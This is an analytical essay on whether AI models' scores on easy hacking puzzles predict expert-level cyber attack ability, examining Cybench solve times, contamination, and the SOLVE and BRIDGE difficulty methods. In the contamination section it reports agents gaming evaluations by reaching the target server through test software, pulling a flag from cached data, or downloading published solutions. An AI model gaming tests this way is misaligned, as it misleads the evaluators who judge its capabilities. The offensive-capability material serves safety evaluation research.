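# Does Success on Novice-Level Cyber Tasks Predict Expert-Level AI Hacking?

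## The question, and how AI hacking is tested

AI companies, government institutes and security firms test large AI models' ability to hack, which means finding and exploiting flaws in software and, in the most demanding tests, working through a whole computer network without human help. The tasks range from puzzles for school competitions to attacks that would take a specialist days. Easy tasks take less work to build and score than hard ones, so testers may be inclined to judge a model's overall ability from them. If a model solves 95% of a set of beginner challenges, how often should we expect it to succeed at a task that takes an expert two working days?

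OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a recent case. Irregular, a security firm that tests new models for their developers, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model averaged 100% on two of three families of single-skill tasks. The firm saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with strong defenses in place. No one could have located the model's limit from the perfect scores alone.

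### Across tasks and across time

The question covers two predictions. A prediction across tasks uses a model's results on easy tasks to predict how the same model will do on hard ones. A prediction across time uses today's results on easy tasks to predict when a later model will solve the hard ones. Either prediction can be wrong while the other is right. For example, if a model gets top scores on beginner puzzles but solves no expert tasks, the prediction across tasks is wrong. If its successor solves the expert tasks six months later, people who treated the beginner scores as an early warning were still right.

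The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every attempt. AISI had expected the test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

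The usual way to predict future performance is to extend a trend line. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that the length of hacking task models complete half the time grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. At that pace, models would complete two-day tasks (16 working hours) half the time by early 2028. AISI treats eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time and asks readers not to take the report as a forecast.

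### From puzzles to networks

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a hacking puzzle that the solver wins by recovering a secret string, the flag. A very simple one might be a line of text in which the author has moved every letter three places along the alphabet. The solver spots the pattern, moves the letters back and reads the flag. A program can check the answer, so nobody has to judge the work.

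Harder challenges keep this format. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, divides the challenges into five categories: attacking web applications, analyzing compiled programs, attacking running programs, cryptography, and miscellaneous problems. In every challenge, someone has planted a flaw and the solver knows that a solution exists.

Exploit development means turning a vulnerability into an exploit. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can abuse, and an exploit is the working code or input that abuses it. Someone may discover that a program crashes on a certain kind of damaged file and still need weeks to craft a file that makes the program run the attacker's commands. Real, up-to-date software may have no usable flaw at all. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about.

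An attack on a network combines many such steps. In Printer Queue, one of OpenAI's test scenarios, the model must reach a machine that holds a failed print job, find sensitive information in the job, and use it to reach the next machine. Testers stage these attacks in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. AISI describes its ranges as networks built by experts, with weaknesses that an attacker exploits in sequence after gaining initial access. When AISI wrote this, the ranges had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts.

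### What goes into a score

A success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, at one task or at a set of them, and it can change a lot depending on how successes are counted. On a benchmark of flaws in web applications, OpenAI averages single attempts because it wants to measure consistency. On its cyber ranges, it counts a scenario as passed if at least one of 16 attempts works. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that succeeds one time in ten would pass a 16-attempt test about 81% of the time, so an average on easy tasks is not directly comparable to a best-of-16 result on hard ones.

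A model's score also depends on two other settings, the token budget and the scaffold. The token budget limits how much text the model can read and write in one attempt (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a long attack scores the same as one that made no progress. The scaffold is the software around the model that lets it run commands, use tools and keep notes. On SWE-bench, which tests programming rather than hacking, AISI found that the best scaffolds of late 2024 raised average success by almost 40% over a bare setup. A poor choice of either setting can lower scores more on long tasks than on short ones.

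Tests also become less useful over time. A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI used to report CTF results at high-school, collegiate and professional level, and now reports only the professional ones. This makes sense for tracking the newest models, but it leaves out the easier results needed to compare novice and expert performance. A test can also be contaminated, meaning that its tasks or solutions appear in a model's training data, which can inflate the model's score without any gain in skill.

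### Three ways to say how hard a task is

Claims about easy and hard tasks mean little until someone defines what makes a task hard. Testers can draw on three sources for this definition.

Expert judgment is the most common way to rate a task's difficulty. Testers sort tasks into levels by the human skill each one needs. AISI's scale has four levels, with apprentice tasks calling for less than a year of experience and expert tasks typically for more than ten. At OpenAI, an in-house specialist assigned the levels, and a collegiate or professional challenge had to require at least two chained steps that nobody could copy from a textbook. Experts consider many aspects of a task at once, but their ratings depend on a few people's sense of what humans find hard.

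Human solve times are an imperfect measure of difficulty, though they seem more objective than expert judgment. CTF contests record how long the first team took to solve each challenge, and other researchers plot success against experts' working time. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that a tedious task may take long without being technically demanding, and that the fastest team is not the average team. Some published times, including the task lengths behind AISI's trend, are also experts' estimates rather than measurements.

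Testers can also define difficulty by the models' own results, so that a task counts as hard if most models fail it. This needs no human solvers, and it suits a test of models because tasks that are hard for people may not be hard for models. However, it also means that success falls with difficulty by definition. The ranking is useful only when it predicts something new, such as the results of a model that was not used to make it.

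### Who relies on the inference

Developers use test results to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI sets two thresholds for hacking ability. A model counts as "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating complete operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI checks this with professional CTF challenges, the web-application benchmark and its cyber ranges. It calls excellence on all three "necessary but not sufficient", so a model that fails any one of them stays below the threshold. OpenAI still applies the stricter safeguards to a model that passes all three, because it can no longer rule the capability out. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three in February 2026, and OpenAI treated it as High even though it had solved none of the challenges in a separate test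 of multi-stage attack scenarios.

This caution covers only one kind of error, because the same rule wrongly clears a model that fails because of a weak scaffold or a small budget.

The higher threshold, "Critical", requires either working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world systems, without human help, or novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that, after preliminary tests of Astra, it could not rule this level out. By September it had decided that Astra met the threshold, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but the company suspected contamination and built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. It also had experts test the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where Astra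 found unknown flaws and turned them into working chains of exploits. OpenAI therefore tested hard tasks directly for its most serious classification. Irregular, by contrast, found no success against fully hardened targets. Both results can be true because each tester chooses its own targets and its own definition of "hardened", so a prediction about "hard tasks" needs to specify which tester's tasks it covers.

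Government testers have tended to interpret their results cautiously. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range that simulates a small company's network. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that the institute concluded the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside, but the institute "cannot say for sure" whether it could attack well-defended ones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded more broadly to the Zero Energy result. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) describes AI progress as changing "the risk calculus for all organisations". Constantin (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the models had their safeguards switched off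 in the Zero Energy test, so the result shows what they can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them.

The most explicit use of the inference is in quantitative risk modeling, which tries to turn test scores into expected damage in dollars. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) describes a method that breaks an attack scenario into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that each step succeeds, and the harm. Experts then estimate how AI changes each figure, judging the AI's ability by the hardest benchmark task it can solve. For example, they estimate how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to the AI could write a particular piece of malware. "Can solve" means that the AI succeeds in more than nine attempts out of ten on that task and on every easier one, and mostly fails on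 harder ones.

In a companion paper, Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine scenarios, using Cybench, a set of 40 CTF challenges, and BountyBench, a set of real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of Cybench, and they translated that score into a single ceiling task, Labyrinth Linguist. This translation depends on the assumption, because a score of 55% could come from a model that always solves the easier 22 tasks and never the other 18, or from one that solves each of the 40 slightly more than half the time. The second model would have no ceiling for an expert to reason from.

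Errors at this point multiply. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances of its steps, each of which depends on the benchmark result *B*:

P(attack) = P(step 1 | *B*) × P(step 2 | step 1, *B*) × … × P(step *n* | step *n* − 1, *B*)

An attack that needs five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, works about 3% of the time. If a more generous reading of the benchmark raises each step to 60%, the attack works nearly 8% of the time. Murray and colleagues found that AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. In the one scenario that nine human experts assessed, their estimates differed more as the benchmark task got harder, as one would expect if nobody quite knows what solving a hard task implies. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes another attempt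 to derive risk thresholds from networks of linked probabilities.

The cyber range results in OpenAI's system card offer a small check on whether models that pass hard tasks can generally pass easier ones too. They cover four related models and 15 scenarios, though one model did not attempt all of them. Excluding one scenario, Leaked Token, each stronger model passed everything the weaker ones passed, and sometimes more. GPT-5.2-Codex passed Leaked Token but the stronger GPT-5.3-Codex did not, after OpenAI had repaired an unintended weakness in the scenario. The results are decent evidence that the pattern holds among similar models from one company, but they don't show whether a human expert would rank the scenarios in the same order of difficulty.

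### One slope, or a break

There are two competing expectations about how success changes from easy tasks to hard ones. The first is that it declines smoothly along a single scale of difficulty. Predicting success on hard tasks then requires knowing the slope, or how fast a model's success rate falls as tasks get harder, which results on easy tasks alone don't show. For example, if beginner challenges take a person five minutes, the model that solves 95% of them has odds of success of 19 to 1 on five-minute tasks. A task of 16 working hours is 192 times as long, or about seven and a half doublings. If each doubling halves the odds, the model will succeed at the long task about 9% of the time. If each doubling cuts the odds by only a quarter, it will succeed about 68% of the time. Saturation makes prediction even harder, because one more solved task near the top of a test changes the odds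 a lot. Solving 38 of 40 tasks gives odds of 19 to 1, while solving 39 gives odds of 39 to 1.

Alternatively, the trend may break at expert level because expert work requires something that easy tasks don't test, in which case results on those tasks would not reveal it. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) argued that CTF challenges were too simple and unrealistic to evaluate advanced systems, and that they poorly represented how defenders monitor a network. OpenAI objects that they test isolated skills along pre-scripted attack paths. In one of OpenAI's range scenarios, the model must discover that a server is running a modified program, find a copy, analyze it and attack the server, whereas a CTF challenge would tell it to analyze a given program. Earlier models completed the scenario only when testers gave them the memory addresses that the exploit needed.

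Irregular's figures also suggest that AI hacking ability varies along more than one scale. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, average success rose from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% on evading detection. Gaps between skills may not last, however. GPT-5.3-Codex completed OpenAI's modified-program scenario with no addresses and no hints, even though its results on professional CTF challenges were no better than its predecessor's.

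## Cybench: difficulty measured by the first human team's solve time

To find out whether success falls smoothly or stops abruptly at expert level, testers need easy and hard tasks on a single scale of human difficulty. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, August 2024) uses 40 challenges from four CTF contests and records each one's first solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve it after its release. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, about 750 times as long, and are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

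Seventeen Cybench tasks come from HackTheBox's Cyber Apocalypse contest, twelve from SekaiCTF, nine from GlacierCTF and two from HKCert, a Hong Kong government contest. Zhang and colleagues class all four contests as professional-level, so a task counts as "easy" because a strong team solved it quickly, not because it was written for beginners. Sixteen tasks are cryptography puzzles, and only two are in the category for attacks on running programs.

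### Guided and unguided scores

A task called MOTP shows how the scoring works. The solver receives the source code of a website that asks for a password and then a one-time code. The source code contains a valid username and password. It also checks the one-time code so loosely that it accepts the value "true" instead of the correct digits. A solver who notices both flaws can log in and read the flag.

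In an unguided run, the model gets the task description and the starting files, and scores one if it finds the flag and zero otherwise. In a guided run, it answers a series of questions that lead towards the flag. For MOTP, the first question asks which file contains the login details, and the fifth asks for the flag. Guided runs produce two scores, one for whether the model found the flag and one for the share of questions it answered correctly. GPT-4o answered four of the five MOTP questions correctly, including the last, so it scored one on the first measure and 0.8 on the second. Only unguided scores allow a fair comparison with first solve times, because the human teams didn't get these questions.

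### The cutoff at 11 minutes

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, with one attempt per task and at most 15 steps per unguided attempt. The scaffold showed the model only its last three steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving seven of the 40 tasks unguided (17.5%). GPT-4o solved five, and Claude 3 Opus and o1-preview solved four each.

No model solved an unguided task with a first solve time above 11 minutes. Together, the models solved eight of the 11 tasks at or below that time. The two best models still solved no unguided task above 11 minutes when the researchers gave them three attempts and tried other scaffolds, although their scores changed. A terminal that kept its state between commands raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 17.5% to 20% but lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5% to 10%.

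Guidance helped models solve harder tasks. With the questions and the better terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the flag in a task that had taken the first human team 2 hours and 3 minutes. This suggests that the models failed some harder tasks because they didn't find the right approach, even though they could carry out the steps. That doesn't explain every failure, since no model solved Robust CBC, the task that took humans longest, even after the questions had pointed it to the right type of attack.

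The cutoff was sharper than a moderate slope would produce. Suppose that each doubling of first solve time halves the odds of success, and that the odds are even at 11 minutes. The chance of solving a task with a first solve time of *t* minutes is then:

P(success) = 11 / (11 + *t*)

This curve predicts about seven successes among the 11 quickest tasks, which matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result. It also predicts about four among the other 29, but Claude solved none of them. If the tasks were independent, a result that low would occur less than 2% of the time. A forecaster in August 2024 would have had good reason to expect either a very steep slope or a real break in the curve, since the hardest task's solve time was 136 times that of the hardest task the models solved.

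### The o1 test

In published results, the cutoff held for about three months. In November 2024, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (the UK's is now the AI Security Institute) published a joint test in which an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved more than 11 Cybench tasks, so at least one of them was above the cutoff. In December, they published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The US institute ran Cybench, allowing ten attempts per task and up to 100 messages per attempt. o1 succeeded in 34.5% of its attempts and solved 18 of the 40 tasks at least once.

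| First solve time | Tasks | Tasks o1 solved at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 11 minutes | 11 | 11 |
| 20 to 36 minutes | 4 | 3 |
| 42 to 75 minutes | 9 | 4 |
| 78 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes | 16 | 0 |

o1 solved only 4 of the 25 tasks that took the first human team more than 40 minutes, and it failed all 160 attempts at the 16 slowest. Between the extremes, its success seems to decline unevenly as solve time increases, rather than drop sharply at one point. Two cryptography tasks show this unevenness. o1 solved Permuted, which had a first solve time of 42 minutes, in every attempt, but neither o1 nor any of the four comparison models ever solved SLCG, which had a first solve time of 29 minutes.

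The older models also did better than they had in August. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview both solved the tasks that had taken the first human team 20 and 32 minutes, in all ten attempts. The 11-minute cutoff was therefore partly a product of the original test setup. The American institute had allowed more steps, shown each model the full record of its work, supplied extra tools such as a decompiler, and fixed bugs in some of the challenges. Its results don't show which of these changes mattered most. A forecaster who took the August cutoff as the models' limit would have been wrong even about models that already existed.

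### From 25% to saturation

According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, most models scored below 25% on Cybench through late 2024, and the big gains came in the second half of 2025. The later figures below come from Anthropic's system cards.

| Model | Results published | Tasks run | Average success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | August 2024 | 40 | 17.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
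| o1 | December 2024 | 40 | 34.5% | US AISI and UK AISI |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 39 | 82% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 37 | 93% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 35 | 100% | Anthropic |

Opus 4.5's 82% implies that it solved tasks o1 could not do at all. Only 24 of the 40 tasks have first solve times below 78 minutes, so even if Opus 4.5 solved those every time, it must have succeeded in more than half of its attempts at the slower ones. Opus 4.6 solved every task it was given at least once in 30 attempts, and Anthropic declared the benchmark saturated. Mythos Preview then solved 35 tasks in all ten attempts at each.

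Anthropic ran fewer tasks each time, citing technical constraints and, for the two Opus models, a lack of time. The Mythos Preview test omitted five tasks, so it included at least 11 of the 16 slowest. Robust CBC may have been one of the five, so the 100% doesn't establish that the model can solve it. Grading also affected the scores. Opus 4.5 had 82% in its own system card, 79% in the card for Opus 4.6 and 89% in the card for Mythos Preview. The 89% appears in a chart, whose values are transcribed in *Cybench*, a web page about the benchmark. That score came after Anthropic discovered that its grader had rejected some correct answers, and the same correction raised Opus 4.6 from 93% to 100%. Differences of a few percentage points between models therefore mean little, but errors of this size are too small to explain the rise from 17.5%.

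### What a forecaster would have got wrong

A first-solve time of 24 hours and 54 minutes is about seven doublings above one of 11 minutes. At eight months per doubling, the rate AISI later estimated for hacking tasks, models starting from the August 2024 results would have covered that distance in the spring of 2029. Mythos Preview had covered all or most of it by April 2026, 20 months after those results.

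How badly the trend failed depends on the starting point. If the five tasks missing from the last test were the five slowest, the slowest remaining task has a first solve time of about four hours. Starting from 11 minutes, the solve time of the hardest tasks models could do doubled four and a half times in 20 months, or once every four and a half months. Starting from the 32 minutes that older models could manage in the American institute's setup, it doubled only about three times, or once every seven months, which is close to AISI's estimate. The comparison is rough because AISI's trend uses experts' working time and a 50% success rate. Still, much of the apparent surprise comes from a first test that understated what the models could do.

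First solve time was more useful for predicting the order in which models would solve the tasks. Most of the tasks that o1 newly solved were just above the old line, and none were among the slowest 16. Zhang and colleagues also weighted each solved task by the logarithm of its first solve time and found that the weighted scores tracked the unweighted ones fairly well. Models that solved harder tasks also solved more tasks, probably because they were all generalists. The researchers say specialized agents might behave differently, for example by solving a few extremely hard tasks but lacking the breadth to solve many others.

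So in August 2024, results on the easier tasks predicted reasonably well which tasks models would solve next, but were little help in estimating how long the hardest ones would take.

### What first solve time measures

First solve time has an advantage over expert ratings because it records what people did. Contest organizers usually set point values before anyone has tried the challenges. The teams also had a reason to hurry, since contests may reward the first solver with extra points or prizes.

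However, a first solve time depends on who entered the contest. If one team in a thousand can solve a task within ten minutes, a contest with 4,500 teams has about a 99% chance of including such a team, while a contest with 800 has about a 55% chance. The same task would look harder in the smaller contest. The real contests differed about this much in size. Zhang and colleagues list 4,493 teams for HackTheBox and 831 for GlacierCTF.

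A typical professional may need far longer than the winners, who practice for such contests and often have code ready from earlier ones. Peters (2025, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*) used Cybench times as reference points to estimate the length of other tasks, and acknowledges that this may have made the time horizons too short. Anthropic sorts its own challenges by roughly how long they would take one person, and its "easy" category includes tasks of up to an hour and a half. A Cybench task with that first solve time is among the benchmark's 14 hardest.

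Teamwork can distort the solve time in either direction. If four people work on one challenge for an hour, the contest records one hour, although they did four hours of work. If they divide the challenges among themselves, each challenge gets one person's attention and several are timed at once.

The order in which a team attempts challenges also affects its solve times, because the clock starts when a challenge is released. A team that begins a challenge two hours into the contest and solves it in 15 minutes has a time of 2 hours and 15 minutes. Teams may leave challenges that look dull or unfamiliar until last. A contest that starts at three in the morning for the strongest teams can also add hours to solve times. SekaiCTF released its challenges in waves, so teams had fewer to choose from at the start, and Zhang and colleagues measured solve times from each release. GlacierCTF released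 all its challenges at once.

Some challenges also require a long computation, such as a search through many possible keys, and the contest clock keeps running while the solvers wait. A model may be unable to wait that long. The American institute's scaffold, for example, stopped any command after 180 seconds, so a model had to find a faster method or split the work up.

Some of the solve times are more reliable than others. SekaiCTF and GlacierCTF announced first solves automatically. HackTheBox published no first solve times, so for each task the researchers used the earliest time among the eight teams that had solved every challenge, though another team may have solved it sooner. HKCert's times are partly guesses. For example, an organizer announced 4 hours and 52 minutes into the contest that four teams had solved MOTP. Because the organizers had labeled MOTP easy, the researchers assumed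 it came out with the second wave of challenges at the four-hour mark, and entered 52 minutes. If it was available from the start, the true time could be more than five times as long.

An error of that size is small compared with Cybench's full range, where the slowest task took about 750 times as long as the quickest. But it is large compared with the gap between 11 and 20 minutes that separated solved tasks from unsolved ones in August 2024. First solve times can distinguish five-minute tasks from five-hour ones, but they can't show precisely where a model's ability ends.

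Even perfectly measured human solve times would be an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for a model, because people and models find different things hard. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compares human teams with autonomous agents in the same contest. About 44% of the human teams solved one logic challenge, compared with about 92% of the agents. In reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does, the agents' solve rate was about ten percentage points lower than the humans'. The agents struggled most with tasks that needed many complicated tools and a long series of dependent steps.

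### Contamination

Cybench is exposed to contamination because all its challenges are public, contest organizers and players publish solutions, and a correct flag scores a point however the model obtained it. Contamination is especially damaging when measuring how success changes with difficulty. A model can recall a memorized flag as easily for a 24-hour task as for a 2-minute one, so memorization can look like expert skill.

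Zhang and colleagues chose recent contests to limit the chance that models had seen the tasks in training. Nearly all the successful runs in their first test involved tasks released after the model's training data ended. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose data ran to April 2024, after all four contests had released their challenges. It was also the best model, but even with this possible advantage, its unguided runs solved no task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes. The researchers cite a warning from an earlier benchmark based on CSAW, a contest run by students at New York University. Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals, which took place before its training data ended, but scored no points on the 2023 finals.

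Using recent tasks no longer gives the protection it did in 2024, because newer models may have trained on all 40 tasks and their solutions. Some developers also train on contest solutions deliberately. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) turns 6,188 public write-ups from 543 contests into training material for hacking agents. It excludes write-ups from the contests in its test benchmarks, which prevents direct copying. But a model may still improve because it has become familiar with the format of such challenges and not because it can handle new situations, an effect that *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes.

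A model with internet access can also look up the answer during the test. *CTFusion* (2026) describes agents requesting files from a benchmark's public repository and from a collection of contest solutions. Zhang and colleagues found two other shortcuts in early runs and closed both. One agent had reached the target server through the test software, and another had recovered a flag from cached data.

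Other evidence suggests that contamination matters less than feared. *AICrypto* (2025) compares success on 85 cryptography challenges with official solutions online and 65 without. Models did no better on the first group, and tended to do worse. This counts against large-scale memorization, at least for the models of 2025. It isn't conclusive, because the challenges with official solutions may have been harder, and players may have published unofficial solutions to the others.

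Irregular's chart of Cybench scores lowers the figures for some older models to correct for contamination. If newer scores are similarly inflated but uncorrected, the chart exaggerates the rise. New or private tasks provide a better check. Scores on Irregular's private challenges, which the firm designs to avoid overlap with public ones, also rose steeply in the second half of 2025. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), AI agents entered a live Cyber Apocalypse contest, from the same series that supplied 17 Cybench tasks. The best agent placed in the top 10% of more than 8,000 registered teams. The agents had about an even chance of solving challenges that took a median participant an hour. They could not have memorized solutions to these new challenges, although they may have benefited from knowing the style of earlier contests.

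## SOLVE and BRIDGE: estimating difficulty without timing people

First solve times come from contests, so a new private challenge has none. Holding a contest for every new task would be expensive and would expose the tasks to contamination. SOLVE avoids this by having an expert score a challenge's difficulty from its code and intended solution. BRIDGE infers a task's difficulty from which AI models solve it and converts the result into human working time.

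### How SOLVE scores a challenge

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* describes a system that the firm was already using on its own challenges. Irregular wants to be able to say that a model reliably solves challenges at level 3, struggles at level 5 and fails at level 7. An evaluator who knows the flaw and the solution rates four components from 0 to 10:

- **Code analysis:** how readable, long and complex the code is, and how much of it an attacker can reach.
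- **Vulnerability discovery:** how complicated the flaws are, how many kinds there are, and whether each sits in one function or arises from several programs interacting.
- **Exploit development:** how hard it is to write the exploit once the flaws are known, including the routine code that delivers it.
- **Expert knowledge:** how much the solver must know about a special field, such as cryptography, beyond ordinary hacking skills.

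SOLVE combines these with a "smooth maximum", which stays close to the highest of the four scores. Irregular gives the formula in *Introducing SOLVE+*, which extends the system to complete attack scenarios, and Irregular says that both versions combine scores in the same way. With *A*, *V*, *X* and *K* for the four components in the order above, it is:

SOLVE score = ln(e^*A* + e^*V* + e^*X* + e^*K* − 3)

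Subtracting 3 cancels out components that score zero. In an invented challenge, a website signs its login tokens with a secret key. The random numbers used in the signatures are slightly predictable, so an attacker who collects enough signatures can work out the key with advanced mathematics.

| Component | What the solver faces | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Code analysis | 60 lines of readable code | 1 |
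| Vulnerability discovery | One suspicious line in the signing function | 2 |
| Exploit development | A short script, for someone who knows the method | 3 |
| Expert knowledge | Mathematics that few security researchers have studied | 8 |

On Irregular's scale, challenges scoring up to 3.9 are "easy" (a newcomer to security research can solve them), 4.0 to 6.9 are "medium" (for experienced researchers), 7.0 to 8.9 are "hard" (for expert researchers), and 9.0 to 10 are "expert" (usually requiring top skills). The average of 3.5 would make this challenge easy, but the formula gives 8.0, which makes it hard. The formula's answer is the sensible one, because a newcomer who reads the code and spots the weak line still can't recover the key. If all four components scored 8, the challenge would score 9.4, which is in the expert band.

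A single score doesn't show what makes a challenge hard. Another challenge could score 8.0 because its flaw is hidden in a huge, obfuscated program, and a model might solve one of the two but not the other. Irregular therefore recommends looking at the component scores as well.

SOLVE also can't rate a search for unknown flaws in advance, because an evaluator has to know what a flaw is to judge how hard it is to find. This rules out zero-day research, which is central to OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. Even a famous flaw like Heartbleed, found in a widely used encryption library, gets a score only as part of a challenge that specifies what the attacker starts with and has to achieve.

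### The DownUnderCTF test

Irregular checked SOLVE against DownUnderCTF 2023, a 48-hour contest run by Australian university societies. Of 2,073 registered teams, 1,424 solved at least one challenge. Irregular chose 16 challenges that were open from the start, covering four categories and a wide range of difficulty, and compared their SOLVE scores with three other measures. Each result is an R², the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line fit to the other explains.

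| Compared with SOLVE scores | R² |
|---|---|
| Difficulty labels from the challenge authors | 0.79 |
| Number of teams that solved the challenge (log scale) | 0.83 |
| First solve time (log scale) | 0.72 |

The number of solving teams and the first solve time don't match each other perfectly either. The R² between them is 0.88, and Irregular expects no predictor of difficulty to do better. That expectation is reasonable because both measures record the same teams attempting the same challenges, so a score computed from the code is unlikely to agree more closely with either. But 0.88 isn't a strict limit. If chance affected the two measures independently and equally, a perfect difficulty score would have an R² of about 0.94 (the square root of 0.88) with each. If the same accidents affected both, as when many teams skip a challenge that looks dull, even a perfect score might fall below 0.88.

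SOLVE did well by that standard, but 16 challenges is a small sample. A common approximation puts the 95% range for the 0.72 at about 0.37 to 0.90, so the differences between the three results may be due to chance. Irregular also chose and scored the challenges itself, and another team's scores might fit less well.

A fit of 0.72 also leaves room for large errors. On tasks whose solve times vary as widely as Cybench's, predicted first solve times would typically be off by almost a factor of three. That is accurate enough to separate a ten-minute task from a ten-hour one, but not to determine which of two hard tasks is harder.

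Irregular names three challenges, "pyny", "vrooom vroom" and "0day blog", as clear outliers and attributes them partly to known weaknesses in the method. For example, SOLVE wasn't designed for reverse-engineering challenges, which may contain no vulnerability to discover, so the evaluators scored the discovery component as zero and sometimes got odd results. The formula also gives too little weight to how hard the code is to read.

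The test is weakest for the hardest challenges. The authors' labels stop at "hard", and some challenges were solved by only a few teams. No team solved one of them, so Irregular entered the full 48 hours as its first solve time. The results support SOLVE's ability to distinguish beginner challenges from hard ones, but they provide little evidence about whether a challenge scored 9 is harder than one scored 8.

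All of these comparisons concern difficulty for humans. Irregular originally wanted a score that depended only on the challenge, not the solver, but warned that human and model difficulty might "significantly diverge". It now says the scale measures human difficulty and calls difficulty for models "a less established concept". Difficulty for people and for models is likely to differ when a challenge requires expert knowledge. Few hackers know the mathematics in the invented challenge, but a model may have been trained on many textbooks about it.

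### How BRIDGE infers difficulty

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) start from the models' results instead. They collected successes and failures from many models and agents on five benchmarks, including Cybench. They had results for only about half of the possible model-task pairs but found this sufficient.

They then applied item response theory, the exam-design method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. If *P* is the chance that a model solves a task, their version is:

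log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* × (*θ* − *b*)

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty and *a* is the task's slope. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. When ability is one unit higher, the odds of success are 2.7 to 1 if the slope is 1, and 20 to 1 if the slope is 3. The fitting procedure finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best explain all the results. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability.

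These units have no meaning in human terms, so Liu and colleagues needed tasks with known human times. They used 170 tasks from METR, a research organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. The tasks range from single computer actions to AI research engineering. Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time:

log(human time) = *m* × *b* + *k*

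The line has an R² of 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time. BRIDGE can use the line to estimate how long a person would take on any task that enough models have attempted, without anyone reading the task.

By this method, the best models of late 2025 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about two hours, and the length of such tasks had been doubling roughly every six months. METR's estimate was seven months. BRIDGE uses METR's tasks and human completion times to set its scale, so the agreement is only partly independent support for METR's trend, although Liu and colleagues present it as independent.

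BRIDGE also shows how much the slope can vary between sets of tasks. On METR's tasks, the best models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks 54 minutes long and 50% of the time on tasks 1.4 hours long, about 1.6 times the length. On GDPval, a set of office and professional tasks from 44 occupations, the same drop took more than a fivefold increase in length, from 20 minutes to 1.8 hours. Using the slope from one set to predict results on the other would have produced badly wrong forecasts. The chart with these figures leaves out Cybench, so BRIDGE provides no slope for hacking tasks.

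### BRIDGE on Cybench and SWE-bench

Liu and colleagues compared BRIDGE's estimates with first solve times on 13 Cybench tasks. Twelve estimates were within a factor of two of the real time. When the researchers asked two language models to estimate the times from the task descriptions, five of Gemini 3 Pro's estimates and one of GPT-5.2's were that close. A simpler method based on each task's average success rate produced two estimates within that range.

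However, the R² was only 0.45, so the estimates explained less than half of the variation in the tasks' real times. This can happen even when estimates are this close, if the real times are similar. The 13 tasks probably covered a small part of Cybench's range. If so, using the same estimate for every task might also have come close to many of the real times.

The other 27 tasks are missing because Liu and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had solved. This was reasonable, because when every model fails a task, the results can't show whether it is just beyond the best model or impossible. But it left BRIDGE untested on the tasks that matter most for predicting expert performance. SOLVE can at least score a challenge before any model has solved it.

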